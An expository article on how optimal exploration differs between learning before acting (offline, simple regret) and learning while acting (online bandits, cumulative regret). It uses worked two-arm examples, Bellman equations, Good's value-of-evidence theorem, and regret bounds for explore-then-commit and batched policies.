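# Learning before acting and learning while acting: how the optimal policy differs

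## What separates learning before acting from learning while acting?

Sequential learning means choosing repeatedly among options of uncertain value and learning about each one by trying it. Statisticians, economists, computer scientists and operations researchers all study this problem, often under different names. The best way to choose depends heavily on whether the results of the trials count or only the choice made after them.

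Suppose a laboratory has forty compounds and money for two hundred tests, after which it will develop one compound. Each test uses up one of the two hundred, whether the compound does well or badly. A doctor with several drugs for one condition and a steady stream of patients also learns from each result, but a bad result means that a patient stayed ill.

The laboratory is in the *offline setting*, where only the payoff from the choice made after the last observation counts. The doctor is in the *online setting*, where every choice yields a payoff that counts and an observation that can improve later choices. In *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) describe the same distinction as one between learning in the laboratory and learning in the field. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) also makes this distinction.

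Researchers call each option an *arm*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The online setting is widely known as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown average winnings and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Arm i has a true average payoff μᵢ, unknown to the decision-maker. The *horizon*, N, is the total number of rounds in which the decision-maker chooses an arm, and R is the number left after the present one. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next arm based on what the decision-maker has learned so far.

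### Beliefs and how they change

The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of μᵢ. After an observation, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation. Throughout, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of an arm's current posterior. The *belief state* summarizes everything learned so far; often it is just the list of every arm's m and s.

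Suppose a drug either works or fails, and μ is the unknown chance that it works. The usual prior is a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is

m = α / (α + β).

Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. Powell and Ryzhov compare three priors, with α and β both equal to 0.1, to 1 or to 10, so m starts at 0.5 in every case. After one success, m rises to 0.92 under the first prior, 0.67 under the second and 0.52 under the third. The parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures, so the third prior is like having already seen twenty patients, and one more changes m very little. The priors differ in standard deviation even before any patient arrives, with s about 0.46, 0.29 and 0.11 respectively.

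For payoffs on a continuous scale the standard choice is a normal prior with normally distributed noise. Here it is easier to work with *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. The new precision is the old precision plus the precision of the observation, and the new m is the average of the old m and the observation, weighted by their precisions. Say the laboratory expects a compound to score 50, with s = 10, and a single test has noise with a standard deviation of 20. The precisions are 1/100 and 1/400, so the prior gets four fifths of the weight. A test result of 70 gives

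m = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54,

and s falls to about 8.9. A second result of 70 would raise m by less, to about 56.7, because there is now more behind the old estimate.

Both examples treat arms as unrelated. Under *correlated beliefs*, observing one arm also changes the estimates for others, as when two compounds share most of their structure. The belief state must then include the covariances between arms. In an example from Powell and Ryzhov, three arms have estimated means of 20, 16 and 22, and a test of the third gives 19. The third estimate drops to about 20.1, and the first two also drop, to about 19.6 and 15.5.

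Before a test, the expected change in m is zero. With α = β = 1, a success raises m to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. Each has a probability of one half, so the average is still 1/2. (If the decision-maker expected a test to raise the estimate, the estimate should already have been higher.) A test can still be worth having because the decision comes after the result. Suppose a rival drug is known to work half the time. The doctor would choose the new drug after a success, with an estimated success rate of 2/3, and the rival after a failure, with a rate of 1/2. These average 7/12, compared with 1/2 without the test. The gain of 1/12 is the new drug's *knowledge gradient*, written ν, which is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean from one more observation of an arm.

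### The two objectives

In the offline setting with k arms, the decision-maker looks for the policy that will

maximise E[ max(m₁, m₂, …, mₖ) ],

where E stands for the expected value and the posterior means are those that hold after the N-th observation. It may seem strange to maximise an estimate when the thing that matters is the true payoff of the arm finally chosen. But given everything learned, the expected value of μᵢ is mᵢ. The best final choice is therefore the arm with the highest m, and that m is its expected payoff. Powell and Ryzhov prove that scoring a policy by its final estimates and scoring it by the true payoffs give the same answer on average. The proof needs a prior that is right on average, which is a real assumption. It also does not carry over to raw sample averages, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

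In the online setting, write x₁ for the arm chosen in the first round, x₂ for the second and so on. The aim is to

maximise E[ μ(x₁) + μ(x₂) + … + μ(x_N) ].

When each payoff is a success or a failure, the online objective is the expected number of successes, as in *An optimal learning method for developing personalized treatment regimes* (2016). The arms chosen along the way affect this objective directly, whereas offline they matter only through the final beliefs they lead to.

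Many results concern a version with no last round, in which later payoffs count for less:

maximise E[ μ(x₁) + γ μ(x₂) + γ² μ(x₃) + … ].

The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round it is delayed. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Discounting can reflect impatience, interest, or the chance that the problem will end without warning. If each round has a chance γ of being followed by another, the same formula gives the expected undiscounted total. The two online versions differ in that R falls by one each round with a fixed horizon, while with discounting the future is as long in round 500 as it was in round 1. With a fixed horizon, an observation in the last round is therefore worth nothing.

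Losses are often more convenient to measure than gains. *Simple regret* is the expected payoff lost by the single choice made after exploration ends, compared with choosing the best arm. *Cumulative regret* is the total expected payoff lost over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm. The best arm's expected payoff does not depend on the policy, so minimising simple regret is the same as maximising the offline objective, and minimising cumulative regret is the same as maximising the undiscounted online objective.

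Suppose one drug cures 60 percent of patients and another cures 50 percent. A doctor who gives the worse drug to 30 of 100 patients has a cumulative regret of three cures, no matter how sure the doctor is by the end about which drug is better. A laboratory could use the worse drug in half its tests and have no simple regret if it then names the better one. If it has a one-in-five chance of naming the wrong one, its simple regret is 0.02 cures for each patient who later gets the chosen drug.

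Besides simple regret, Powell and Ryzhov list two other offline measures. The probability of correct selection is the chance of choosing exactly the best arm, and a looser version accepts any arm within a set distance of the best. These measures can disagree with simple regret. If the laboratory confuses the best compound with a nearly identical one, it loses almost no payoff, but the choice is a complete failure under the correct-selection measure.

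Online learning involves a choice between *exploitation*, acting on present estimates, and *exploration*, trying an arm to learn more about it. Powell and Ryzhov give the example of a commuter with five routes to a new job. The estimated times are 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 minutes, with standard deviations of 4, 6, 2, 10 and 12. The *greedy policy*, which always takes the arm that looks best, picks the 22-minute route. But if beliefs are normally distributed, the 30-minute route has about one chance in ten of averaging under 15 minutes, against about one in twenty-five for the 22-minute route. Testing the 30-minute route online adds an expected eight minutes to tomorrow morning's commute. If a friend could drive it the week before, the commuter could leave those eight minutes out of the decision.

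The question of which routes the friend should drive would remain. The web page *Optimal Learning*, which shares its title with the book, points out that offline learning still involves a trade-off between exploration and exploitation whenever there is a budget. Testing an option that is unlikely to be the best leaves one less test for telling the two leading options apart. This trade-off is about how to use a limited number of tests, though, rather than about giving up payoffs.

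### Two confusions about the word "offline"

Offline learning can follow a fixed plan or adapt as results come in. A company that orders four regional market studies before a national launch, and chooses all four at the start, is following a fixed plan. The laboratory can instead run fifty tests, drop the compounds that have fallen far behind, and spend the remaining money on the close contenders. It is still learning offline, because no test result is itself a payoff.

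Whether adapting helps depends on the aim. In the normal model with known noise, each test of an arm shrinks s by an amount that does not depend on the result, so if the laboratory only wanted to reduce its uncertainty, it could fix the whole schedule on the first day and lose nothing. If it wants to pick the best compound, the choice of tests should also depend on the current estimates, which it cannot know on the first day.

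The second confusion comes from machine learning, where "offline learning" usually means fitting a model to a fixed, existing dataset, and "online" covers any procedure that takes in data one step at a time. The laboratory's adaptive screening would be online by that usage, as Powell and Ryzhov point out, even though how well the compounds do during the tests doesn't matter. In the sense used here, an offline decision-maker still chooses what to observe.

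### Origins

The mathematics began with the study of medical treatments. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) worked out how to judge from two small samples which of two unknown probabilities is likely to be larger, to help plan further research.

A separate line of research came from factory inspection. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, an inspector draws a few items from a lot and then accepts the lot, rejects it or draws a second sample. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald extended the idea to sequential tests, in which observations arrive one at a time and the tester may stop after any of them. In these methods, the data determine how many observations the tester takes, but not which of several arms they come from.

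*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) studies that step. In its memoir of Herbert Robbins, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) treats the paper as the start of research on bandits. Robbins imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. He stressed that there is "no terminal decision to make", so the whole problem is choosing which coin to toss next. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose as much as 50 cents per toss, on average, compared with always tossing the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst case to about 17 cents in the long run. Robbins also showed that the average loss per toss can shrink to zero. One rule that achieves this is to toss the coin with the better record, except on a fixed schedule of increasingly rare tosses that go to each coin regardless of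 its record.

The offline problem developed mostly elsewhere, in statistics and later in computer simulation. Powell and Ryzhov name ranking and selection, which studies how to pick the best of a finite set of alternatives after a limited number of tests, as one of its earliest forms. But Robbins considered both problems. In the same paper, he described a treatment that an experimenter can apply at any intensity, where the intensity that produces the greatest response is unknown. He asked how to choose successive intensities to maximise the expected sum of the responses "or, alternatively", to estimate the best intensity.

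## Why do the same beliefs call for different actions?

An example with two arms shows how this happens. The *safe arm* gives a known reward of 0.6 every round. The *risky arm* gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its chance of success is unknown and has a uniform prior (a beta distribution with α = β = 1). The risky arm's expected reward is therefore m = 0.5, so the safe arm currently looks better by 0.1.

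Suppose first that the decision-maker can test the risky arm once, for free, before a single choice that counts. As with the new drug earlier, m is equally likely to rise to 2/3, which makes the risky arm the better choice, or to fall to 1/3, which leaves the safe arm ahead. The choice is therefore worth

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6333,

compared with 0.6 without the test. Offline, the decision-maker should always take the test.

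Online, the same trial uses up a round and lowers that round's expected payoff by 0.1, because the risky arm yields 0.5 on average and the safe arm yields 0.6. With two rounds in total, trying the risky arm first has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.6333 = 1.1333, while the safe arm yields 1.2 over both rounds. The decision-maker should now choose the safe arm in both rounds, even though the beliefs are the same. With more rounds, the decision-maker has more time to use what the trial reveals.

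### Working backwards

The decision-maker can find the best plan over a longer horizon by working backward from the last round. Nothing learned in that round can help later, so the best choice there is the arm with the higher m. This gives a value to every belief state that could arise by then. Those values determine the best choice in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Take three rounds, with the risky arm first. If it fails, m is 1/3 and two rounds are left. Even a success in the second round would only bring m back to 1/2, so there is no point in trying again, and the safe arm earns 1.2. If the first trial succeeds, m is 2/3. Playing the risky arm again then earns 2/3 on average in the second round. A second success, with probability 2/3, raises m to 3/4 for the last round. A failure lowers m to 1/2, and the decision-maker switches to the safe arm. From the first success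 onwards, this is worth

2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.3667.

Trying the risky arm first is therefore worth

0.5 + ½ × 1.3667 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.7833,

slightly less than the 1.8 from the safe arm.

With four rounds, the order reverses. After a first failure the safe arm earns 1.8 over the remaining three rounds. After a first success, the risky arm again earns 2/3 in the next round. A second success leaves two rounds with m = 3/4, which are worth 3/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5. A failure leaves two rounds with the safe arm, worth 1.2. The position after a first success is thus worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.0667, and the whole plan is worth

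0.5 + ½ × 2.0667 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.4333,

compared with 2.4 from the safe arm. One extra round is enough to change the best first move.

Powell (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization and Learning*, draws a decision tree for a similar problem, with the same uniform prior and a choice between continuing and stopping. A success followed by a failure is on a different branch from a failure followed by a success, but both lead to the same belief state, α = β = 2. The order of the results doesn't affect what to do next, so the backward calculation needs only the belief state and can treat the two branches as one.

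### Keeping the right to revise

In explore-then-commit, a simpler approach, the decision-maker fixes the number of trials in advance and then stays with whichever arm has the higher m. The table compares the expected total payoffs.

| Rounds in total | Safe arm throughout | One risky trial, then commit | Risky arm first, then adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2000 | 1.1333 | 1.1333 |
| 3 | 1.8000 | 1.7667 | 1.7833 |
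| 4 | 2.4000 | 2.4000 | 2.4333 |
| 5 | 3.0000 | 3.0333 | 3.0867 |

With five rounds, the best number of trials to fix in advance is one. The total falls to 2.95 with two trials and 2.8 with three, because each extra trial loses another 0.1 and leaves fewer rounds to use the result.

The adaptive plan earns 0.0533 more than the best fixed plan. Both start with one trial and continue with the risky arm if it succeeds. The fixed plan then plays that arm for all four remaining rounds, whatever happens. The adaptive plan returns to the safe arm if the second play fails, because m is then 1/2, and gains 0.1 in each of the last three rounds. A success followed by a failure has a probability of 1/6, so this switch accounts for 0.05 of the difference. The other 0.0033 comes from the chance to switch later, after two successes and two failures.

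With four rounds, trying the risky arm once and then committing to one arm only breaks even with always playing the safe arm, so the whole gain from trying the risky arm comes from being able to switch arms later. Over long horizons, a plan with separate learning and commitment phases falls further behind one that keeps adapting in total payoff.

### The two equations

Let b be the belief state and b′ᵢ the belief state after one more observation of arm i, which is random until the result is in. In the offline setting, the final choice counts as the last of the R rounds left. The best achievable value online is then

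V(b, R) = maxᵢ { mᵢ + E[ V(b′ᵢ, R − 1) ] },

and offline it is

W(b, R) = maxᵢ E[ W(b′ᵢ, R − 1) ].

In the last round both are simply the highest posterior mean:

V(b, 0) = W(b, 0) = maxᵢ mᵢ.

These are *Bellman equations*, which define the value of a position by the values of the positions that can follow it. As written, they differ only in the term mᵢ, the expected payoff of the present round. Because this term enters again in every later round, V and W measure quite different things when R is large.

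Because of this term, an online decision-maker who observes arm i gives up payoff equal to the gap between the highest m and mᵢ. Offline, a test may use up part of a budget or cost money, but the amount doesn't depend on how good the tested arm is.

Powell and Ryzhov give an offline example in which a bank considers a loan of $100,000. The bank earns $10,000 if the borrower repays and loses the whole sum if the borrower defaults. Since 5 percent of borrowers default, lending without further information has an expected profit of $4,500. A credit report would put the borrower in one of three classes. The lowest class contains 18 percent of borrowers, and about 11 percent of them default. A loan to this class loses about $2,200 on average, so the bank would refuse it. Avoiding these loans raises the expected profit to about $4,900, so the report is worth up to $400. The bank can compare that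 figure with the price of the report before it lends anything. A bank that learned the same thing by lending would lose money on defaults while it learned.

The number of later choices also matters, because an online trial can improve every remaining round, while an offline test improves only one final choice. In the safe-and-risky example, one trial followed by a commitment loses 0.1 once and gains 0.0333 in each later round. It breaks even at R = 3 later rounds, which is the four-round problem in the table. With discounting and no last round, the later rounds have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). This equals 3 at γ = 0.75, so a decision-maker with a higher γ should make the trial. If the decision-maker can revise the choice later instead of committing, the trial becomes worthwhile at somewhat lower values of R and γ.

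Trying an option with a lower expected reward can be worthwhile even when only one round remains in which to use the result. Powell and Ryzhov describe a baseball coach with two at-bats to fill and three candidates. Player A has 36 hits in 100 at-bats, B has 1 in 3 and C has 7 in 22. The coach treats each player's batting average as his chance of a hit and updates it after every at-bat. Starting with A gives 0.720 expected hits over the two at-bats. Starting with B gives 0.740, although B's average is lower (0.333 against 0.360). A hit would raise B's average to 0.500, so B would bat again. If B failed, A would bat next. Compared with using A twice, starting with B lowers expected hits by about 0.027 in the first at-bat and raises them by about 0.047 in the second. Starting with C gives only 0.678. C's record is also short, but a hit would raise his average only to 0.348, still below A's,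 so his at-bat could not change the coach's next choice.

The two settings also differ in when learning stops. In the online example, the decision-maker should give up the risky arm after one failure if there are four or five rounds in total. There is still a 16 percent chance that the arm's true success rate is above 0.6, but trying it further would be expected to lose more reward than it gained. Offline, free tests would still be worth having. Three more successes, which have a probability of one in ten, would raise m from 1/3 to 2/3, so three more tests would add 0.0067 to the value of the final choice. One or two more tests would add nothing, since even two successes would raise m only to 0.6.

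When one arm's payoff is known, the online decision-maker never has reason to return to the uncertain arm once switching to the known arm is optimal. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) shows this for a broad class of ways of weighting future rounds. Playing the known arm reveals nothing, so beliefs about the uncertain arm stay the same, while the time left to benefit from learning does not increase. The decision-maker therefore only has to choose when to stop experimenting, and after stopping may permanently miss a better arm.

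The same paper describes a break-even payoff for the known arm, below which the uncertain arm is the better first choice. For the risky arm with its uniform prior, the backward calculation gives a break-even payoff of 0.5 with one round, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three, 0.616 with four and 0.636 with five. The safe arm's payoff is 0.6, so the risky arm is the better first choice only with four or five rounds. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) dates the optimal solution for problems with one uncertain arm and a fixed horizon to 1956.

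### Why free information does not hurt

The offline decision-maker took the free test without calculating its price. I. J. Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) proves that this is right in general, because a decision-maker can expect to do at least as well by using more evidence, provided it is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and the question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that lay behind it. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on only part of it, if both follow correctly from the evidence they use.

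For a choice among arms, the proof takes one line:

E[ maxᵢ m′ᵢ ] ≥ maxᵢ E[ m′ᵢ ] = maxᵢ mᵢ.

Here m′ᵢ is the posterior mean of arm i after the observation. On the left, the decision-maker picks the best arm after seeing the result. In the middle, they must pick one before seeing it. Picking afterwards cannot lower the expected payoff, since the decision-maker can ignore the result and choose the arm they would have picked before. The equality on the right holds because the expected change in each m is zero. The gain is zero only if some arm is a best choice whatever the result, as with one more at-bat for player C.

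Others found this argument before Good. Torsell traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good acknowledged the treatment of sampling information in Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Hosiasson showed that the total expected gain from a series of bets is at least as large for a bettor who begins with more information. Her bettor learns before acting, but the information is useful in every bet, as it is in every later round of the online problem.

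*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that extra observations also cannot lower the expected value of the best action when the choice is one step in a longer problem and that value includes the payoffs of later decisions. The paper treats this as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, which describes when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker.

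*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three of the conditions for Good's theorem. First, the decision-maker's acts must not change the probabilities of the states of the world. This can fail when other people react. If insurers can see who has taken a free genetic test and charge those people more, a person may do better without the test. Second, the decision-maker must be dynamically consistent, meaning that they will later act on the result as planned. Someone who knows they will panic at a single bad result might reasonably prefer not to see it. Third, the prior must be proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one even over infinitely many possibilities.

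### Why this does not settle what to buy

Good's conclusion includes the proviso "provided that the cost is negligible". An online trial usually has a cost, even if no money changes hands, because the decision-maker gives up a round with a better-looking arm. Wheeler describes the received view that supposed exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden cost of learning, and that once this cost is explicit, the decision-maker must weigh it against the quality of the choice. Trying the risky arm has a clear cost here, so turning down the trial with three rounds to go is consistent with Good's theorem.

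The theorem's comparison also assumes that the decision can wait. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state the theorem as a rule about postponing a "terminal decision" to observe a free experiment that might change it, then cover how much the decision-maker should be willing to pay for an experiment. In the online setting, the decision can't wait, because every round requires a choice that counts.

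Decision analysts subtract the cost of a sample from its value to get the *expected net gain of sampling*. Both must be in the same unit, which can be awkward when a laboratory is comparing the price of a test with the merits of a drug. In the online problem, both are already payoffs. With three rounds, trying the risky arm first gives up 0.1 in the first round and gains 0.0833 in the later ones, a net loss of 0.0167. The later gain rises to 0.1333 with four rounds and 0.1867 with five, both more than the 0.1 given up.

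Good's theorem applies directly online when making an observation doesn't reduce the expected immediate payoff. After two successes and one failure, the risky arm has m = 0.6, the same as the safe arm, so choosing it provides an observation without lowering the expected payoff in that round. With two rounds left, choosing the risky arm first gives an expected total payoff of 1.24, compared with 1.2 for the safe arm. An online decision-maker should therefore break a tie with a known arm in favour of the uncertain one.

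### When the two settings agree

The conflict disappears if the decision-maker sees every arm's result whatever the choice. A small investor can follow the price of every share without owning any, and buying one doesn't noticeably affect the prices of the others. In the online equation, b′ᵢ is then the same for every i, and so is the expected future value. Only mᵢ is left to compare, so the best online policy is the greedy one. Offline, there is no need to decide what to test, and the final choice also goes to the arm with the highest m.

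With this kind of feedback, a decision-maker with three rounds would start with the safe arm and watch how the risky one does. The expected payoff is 0.6 in the first round, 0.6333 in the second and 0.65 in the third, for a total of 1.8833. Starting with either arm would earn less if the decision-maker saw only the chosen arm's result. But the bank, as Powell and Ryzhov point out, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so it may sometimes approve a loan that its own policy would refuse, to see whether the applicant repays.

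The optimal choice is also the same in both settings in the last round, when there is no later choice to improve. If no possible series of results could change a later choice, the online decision-maker can again be greedy, and the offline one has no reason to prefer one test to another. If all the arms have the same m and there is just one more choice to come, the online decision-maker gives up no immediate expected reward by observing one arm rather than another, so both decision-makers should observe the arm with the highest knowledge gradient. With more rounds to come, they may choose different arms even when every m is the same, because the online decision-maker also has to consider how much reward it will give up to make later observations.

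## How much is lost by learning first and acting afterwards?

In the five-round example, the best plan with a fixed number of trials earned 0.0533 less than the plan that kept adapting. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculated how large this kind of loss becomes over a long horizon of T rounds. They considered two arms whose payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and whose true means differ by Δ. One of their examples is a company with two website layouts. It can show both for a while and then keep the one that seems to earn more, or it can keep choosing between them all month.

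An explore-then-commit policy, in their definition, alternates between the two arms, stops at some point and uses a single arm for all the remaining rounds. It may fix the length of the test in advance or let the results decide when to stop. A fully sequential policy can change arms in any round. For the best policies of each type, cumulative regret eventually grows like

c × log(T) / Δ,

where log is the natural logarithm. The table gives the smallest possible constant c for each type. The figures in brackets are the values of this expression for Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000.

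| | Fixed test length, then commit | Test that stops on the data, then commit | Fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ unknown | no length works | 4 (553) | 2 (276) |
| Δ known | 4 (553) | 1 (138) | 1/2 (69) |

When Δ is unknown, as it usually is, separating the two phases doubles the regret. A regret of 553 corresponds to about 5,500 rounds with the worse arm, and 276 to about 2,800. Both regrets are small compared with the 100,000 that a decision-maker would lose by using the worse arm every time.

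### Where the factor of two comes from

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on the regret of any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whatever the true means are. Such a policy has to keep trying the worse arm until it has enough evidence that this arm is worse.

Evidence here is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If two hypotheses put the mean of one of these arms a distance g apart, each observation of that arm adds g²/2, on average, to the evidence for the true hypothesis. The total evidence must reach about log T. Roughly speaking, this is because a permanent mistake loses ΔT in reward, so its probability should be no more than about 1/T, which requires a likelihood ratio of about T.

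A fully sequential policy uses the better arm in nearly every round, so it learns that arm's mean almost exactly without adding any regret. Only the worse arm's mean remains uncertain, and it would have to be at least Δ higher than it is for the ranking to be wrong. Each observation of the worse arm adds Δ²/2 to the evidence against this, so the policy needs 2 log(T)/Δ² of them. Each one adds Δ to the regret, for a total of 2 log(T)/Δ.

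An explore-then-commit policy has seen both arms equally often when it has to choose one. Its ranking could be wrong because both estimates are off by Δ/2, one too high and the other too low. A pair of observations, one from each arm, adds only 2 × (Δ/2)²/2 = Δ²/4 to the evidence against this possibility. The policy therefore needs twice as many observations of the worse arm as a policy that learns while acting. After committing, it still observes the chosen arm but can no longer act on what it learns.

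The Lai–Robbins bound also covers other payoff distributions and more than two arms. A policy must use each inferior arm at least about log(T)/D times, where D is the average evidence per observation against the closest distribution that would make that arm the best. The total regret is at least the sum of the losses from using these arms that many times.

If the decision-maker knows Δ, the alternatives to rule out are further from the truth and therefore easier to reject. Once the better arm's mean is known, the other mean must be either Δ below it or Δ above it. These possibilities are 2Δ apart, so each observation of the other arm gives four times as much evidence as before, and the constant falls from 2 to 1/2. For explore-then-commit, the only alternative is that the two means are swapped. Each pair of observations then adds Δ² to the evidence, and the constant is 1.

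### What the constants mean at a realistic horizon

These constants describe what happens as T grows without limit. For a test of fixed length, the regret at any horizon has an exact formula, which Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, also sets out. If the policy observes each arm n times and then picks the one with the higher average, its regret is

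Δn + Δ(T − 2n) × P(wrong arm),

where P(wrong arm) is the chance that a normal variable falls more than Δ√(n/2) standard deviations below its mean. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the best n is 2,276. The test itself then costs about 228, and the chance of about 1 in 2,700 of picking the wrong arm adds another 37. The total is 265, less than half of the 553 in the table.

The best n depends heavily on Δ, so a fixed test length fails when Δ is unknown. If the true difference is 0.05 and the decision-maker still observes each arm 2,276 times, the regret is about 2,400, compared with about 430 at the best test length for that difference.

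A policy that uses the data to decide when to stop exploring does much better at the same horizon. For known Δ, Garivier and colleagues use a rule based on Wald's sequential tests, which alternates between the arms until one arm's total payoff is ahead by log(TΔ²)/Δ, or about 92 here. That takes about 920 pairs on average, and the regret is about 100, including the expected loss from choosing the wrong arm. When Δ is unknown, the required lead depends on the number of observations so far. The policy can stop after about 660 pairs if the observed averages differ by 0.2, but needs about 2,200 if they differ by 0.1.

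Garivier and colleagues also simulated these policies with Δ = 0.2. Over long horizons, the results roughly matched the constants, and the policies ranked in the predicted order. Over short horizons they did not, and the explore-then-commit policy for unknown Δ did very well. The others overtook it only once TΔ² was much larger than 10, which for Δ = 0.1 means horizons much longer than 1,000 rounds.

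Balsubramani reports a similar problem with the Lai–Robbins bound. He simulated policies choosing among ten popular films, where the payoff was 1 if a viewer had rated the film at least four stars out of five. Even after 20,000 rounds, policies that are optimal in the long run had less regret than the asymptotic formula gives, and one had only 56 percent as much. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only concerns the limit, but the formula can't be used to forecast regret in a month-long website test. The factor of two is a better estimate of the relative loss from separate phases than log(T)/Δ is of the actual loss, though it too holds only for long horizons.

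### The assumption of equal testing

The lower bounds for explore-then-commit assume that the policy observes both arms equally often before it commits. Garivier and colleagues justify this by noting that equal testing is the best way to identify the better of two normal arms with the same variance. Without the assumption, explore-then-commit would have no special lower bound, because a policy could choose arms fully sequentially, never commit, and still count as explore-then-commit. Balsubramani makes the same point and treats alternating between the arms as one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore covers policies that test evenly and commit once, which is how most people would run a website experiment.

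With more than two arms, testing them all equally is usually no longer the best way to find the best one. Garivier and colleagues studied a policy that divides its tests in the best proportions for identifying the best arm and then commits to an arm. If there are K arms and all the inferior ones are equally bad, the policy's long-run regret is at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the Lai–Robbins bound. It therefore exceeds the bound by up to 100 percent with two arms, 50 percent with five and 10 percent with 101. They conjecture that the factor is again two when two arms are far better than the rest, because the problem then almost reduces to one with two arms.

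### How a few extra stages help

A test that uses the data to decide when to stop requires someone to check the results after every pair, which is often impractical. In a clinical trial, doctors treat a group of patients together and wait for the outcomes before planning the next group. In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) asked how much regret is unavoidable if the decision-maker can look at the results only between a small number of batches.

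The policy splits each batch except the last equally between two arms. If one arm is clearly ahead at the end of a batch, the policy uses it for all remaining rounds. Otherwise it runs another, larger batch. In the last batch it always uses the arm with the higher average, because nothing it learns there can help later.

With two batches, there is only one test, and its length t must be set before Δ is known. If the difference is large, the test adds regret proportional to t. If the difference is around 1/√t, the test can easily miss it, and using the wrong arm from then on adds regret of about T/√t. The two losses balance when t is about T^(2/3), and the worst-case regret is then of the same order. A third batch allows a shorter first test, which detects the large differences. The longer second test takes place only when the difference is probably small, so each use of the worse arm loses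 little.

| Number of batches | Worst-case regret grows like | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) × (log T)^(1/7) | 3,900 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) × (log T)^(1/5) | 2,700 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) × (log T)^(7/31) | 2,300 |
| No limit | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The values leave out constant factors, so they show only roughly how quickly the loss falls. Most of the improvement comes from the third batch. Perchet and colleagues also prove that no other policy with the same number of batches can reduce the worst-case loss by more than logarithmic factors.

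The batches need to differ greatly in size. With three batches, the policy checks the results after roughly 3,900 rounds and again after 95,000 (also leaving out constants). With five equal batches, the first check would come at round 200,000. By then the policy would have used the worse arm 100,000 times, losing 10,000 in expected reward if Δ = 0.1.

In simulations with normal payoffs and Δ = 0.1, five well-chosen batches had lower regret than UCB2, a standard policy that used about 50 batches, for horizons between 10,000 and 40,000. In most other cases UCB2 had lower regret but needed far more batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the theory to K arms. Achieving the best worst-case growth rate of regret takes on the order of log log T batches, while matching the log(T)/Δ rate takes on the order of log T.

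A different way to recover the loss is to test twice. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, proposed a policy with four stages:

1. Test both arms equally for a short time.
2. Use the arm that looks better for a longer time.
3. Test only the other arm, until its average is clearly higher or lower than the first arm's.
4. Commit to the better of the two.

The second stage estimates the leading arm's mean precisely, and usually adds little regret because that arm is usually the better one. Only the other arm's mean is then uncertain, as it is for a fully sequential policy. This lowers the constant from 4 to 2 when Δ is unknown, and to 1/2 when Δ is known. The result is compatible with the lower bounds of Garivier and colleagues, which cover only policies that commit once. Jin and colleagues also describe versions that look at the results only a constant number of times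 on average, however large T is.

The guarantee is again for very long horizons. When Δ is unknown, one version of the policy has observed the leading arm (log T)² times by the end of the second stage, or only about 190 times when T is a million. The standard error of that arm's average is then about 0.07, nearly as large as a difference of 0.1 between the arms. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that small differences are a problem here and add a safeguard for two arms, which returns the policy to testing both if the third stage goes on too long.

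### How many patients should be in a trial?

Medical statisticians, including Anscombe and Colton in 1963, worked on a version of this problem long before the research on batches. Suppose N patients will have a certain disease. A doctor can put n of them in a trial and then give all the others whichever treatment did better. A larger trial makes the later choice more reliable but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it.

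Suppose the standard treatment works for exactly half of patients, and the new one has an unknown success rate with a uniform prior. The trial then needs to test only the new treatment. If the doctor knew the true rate from the start and chose the better treatment, each patient's chance of success would be 5/8 on average. A patient in the trial has a chance of 1/2, so a trial with n patients loses n/8 successes on average.

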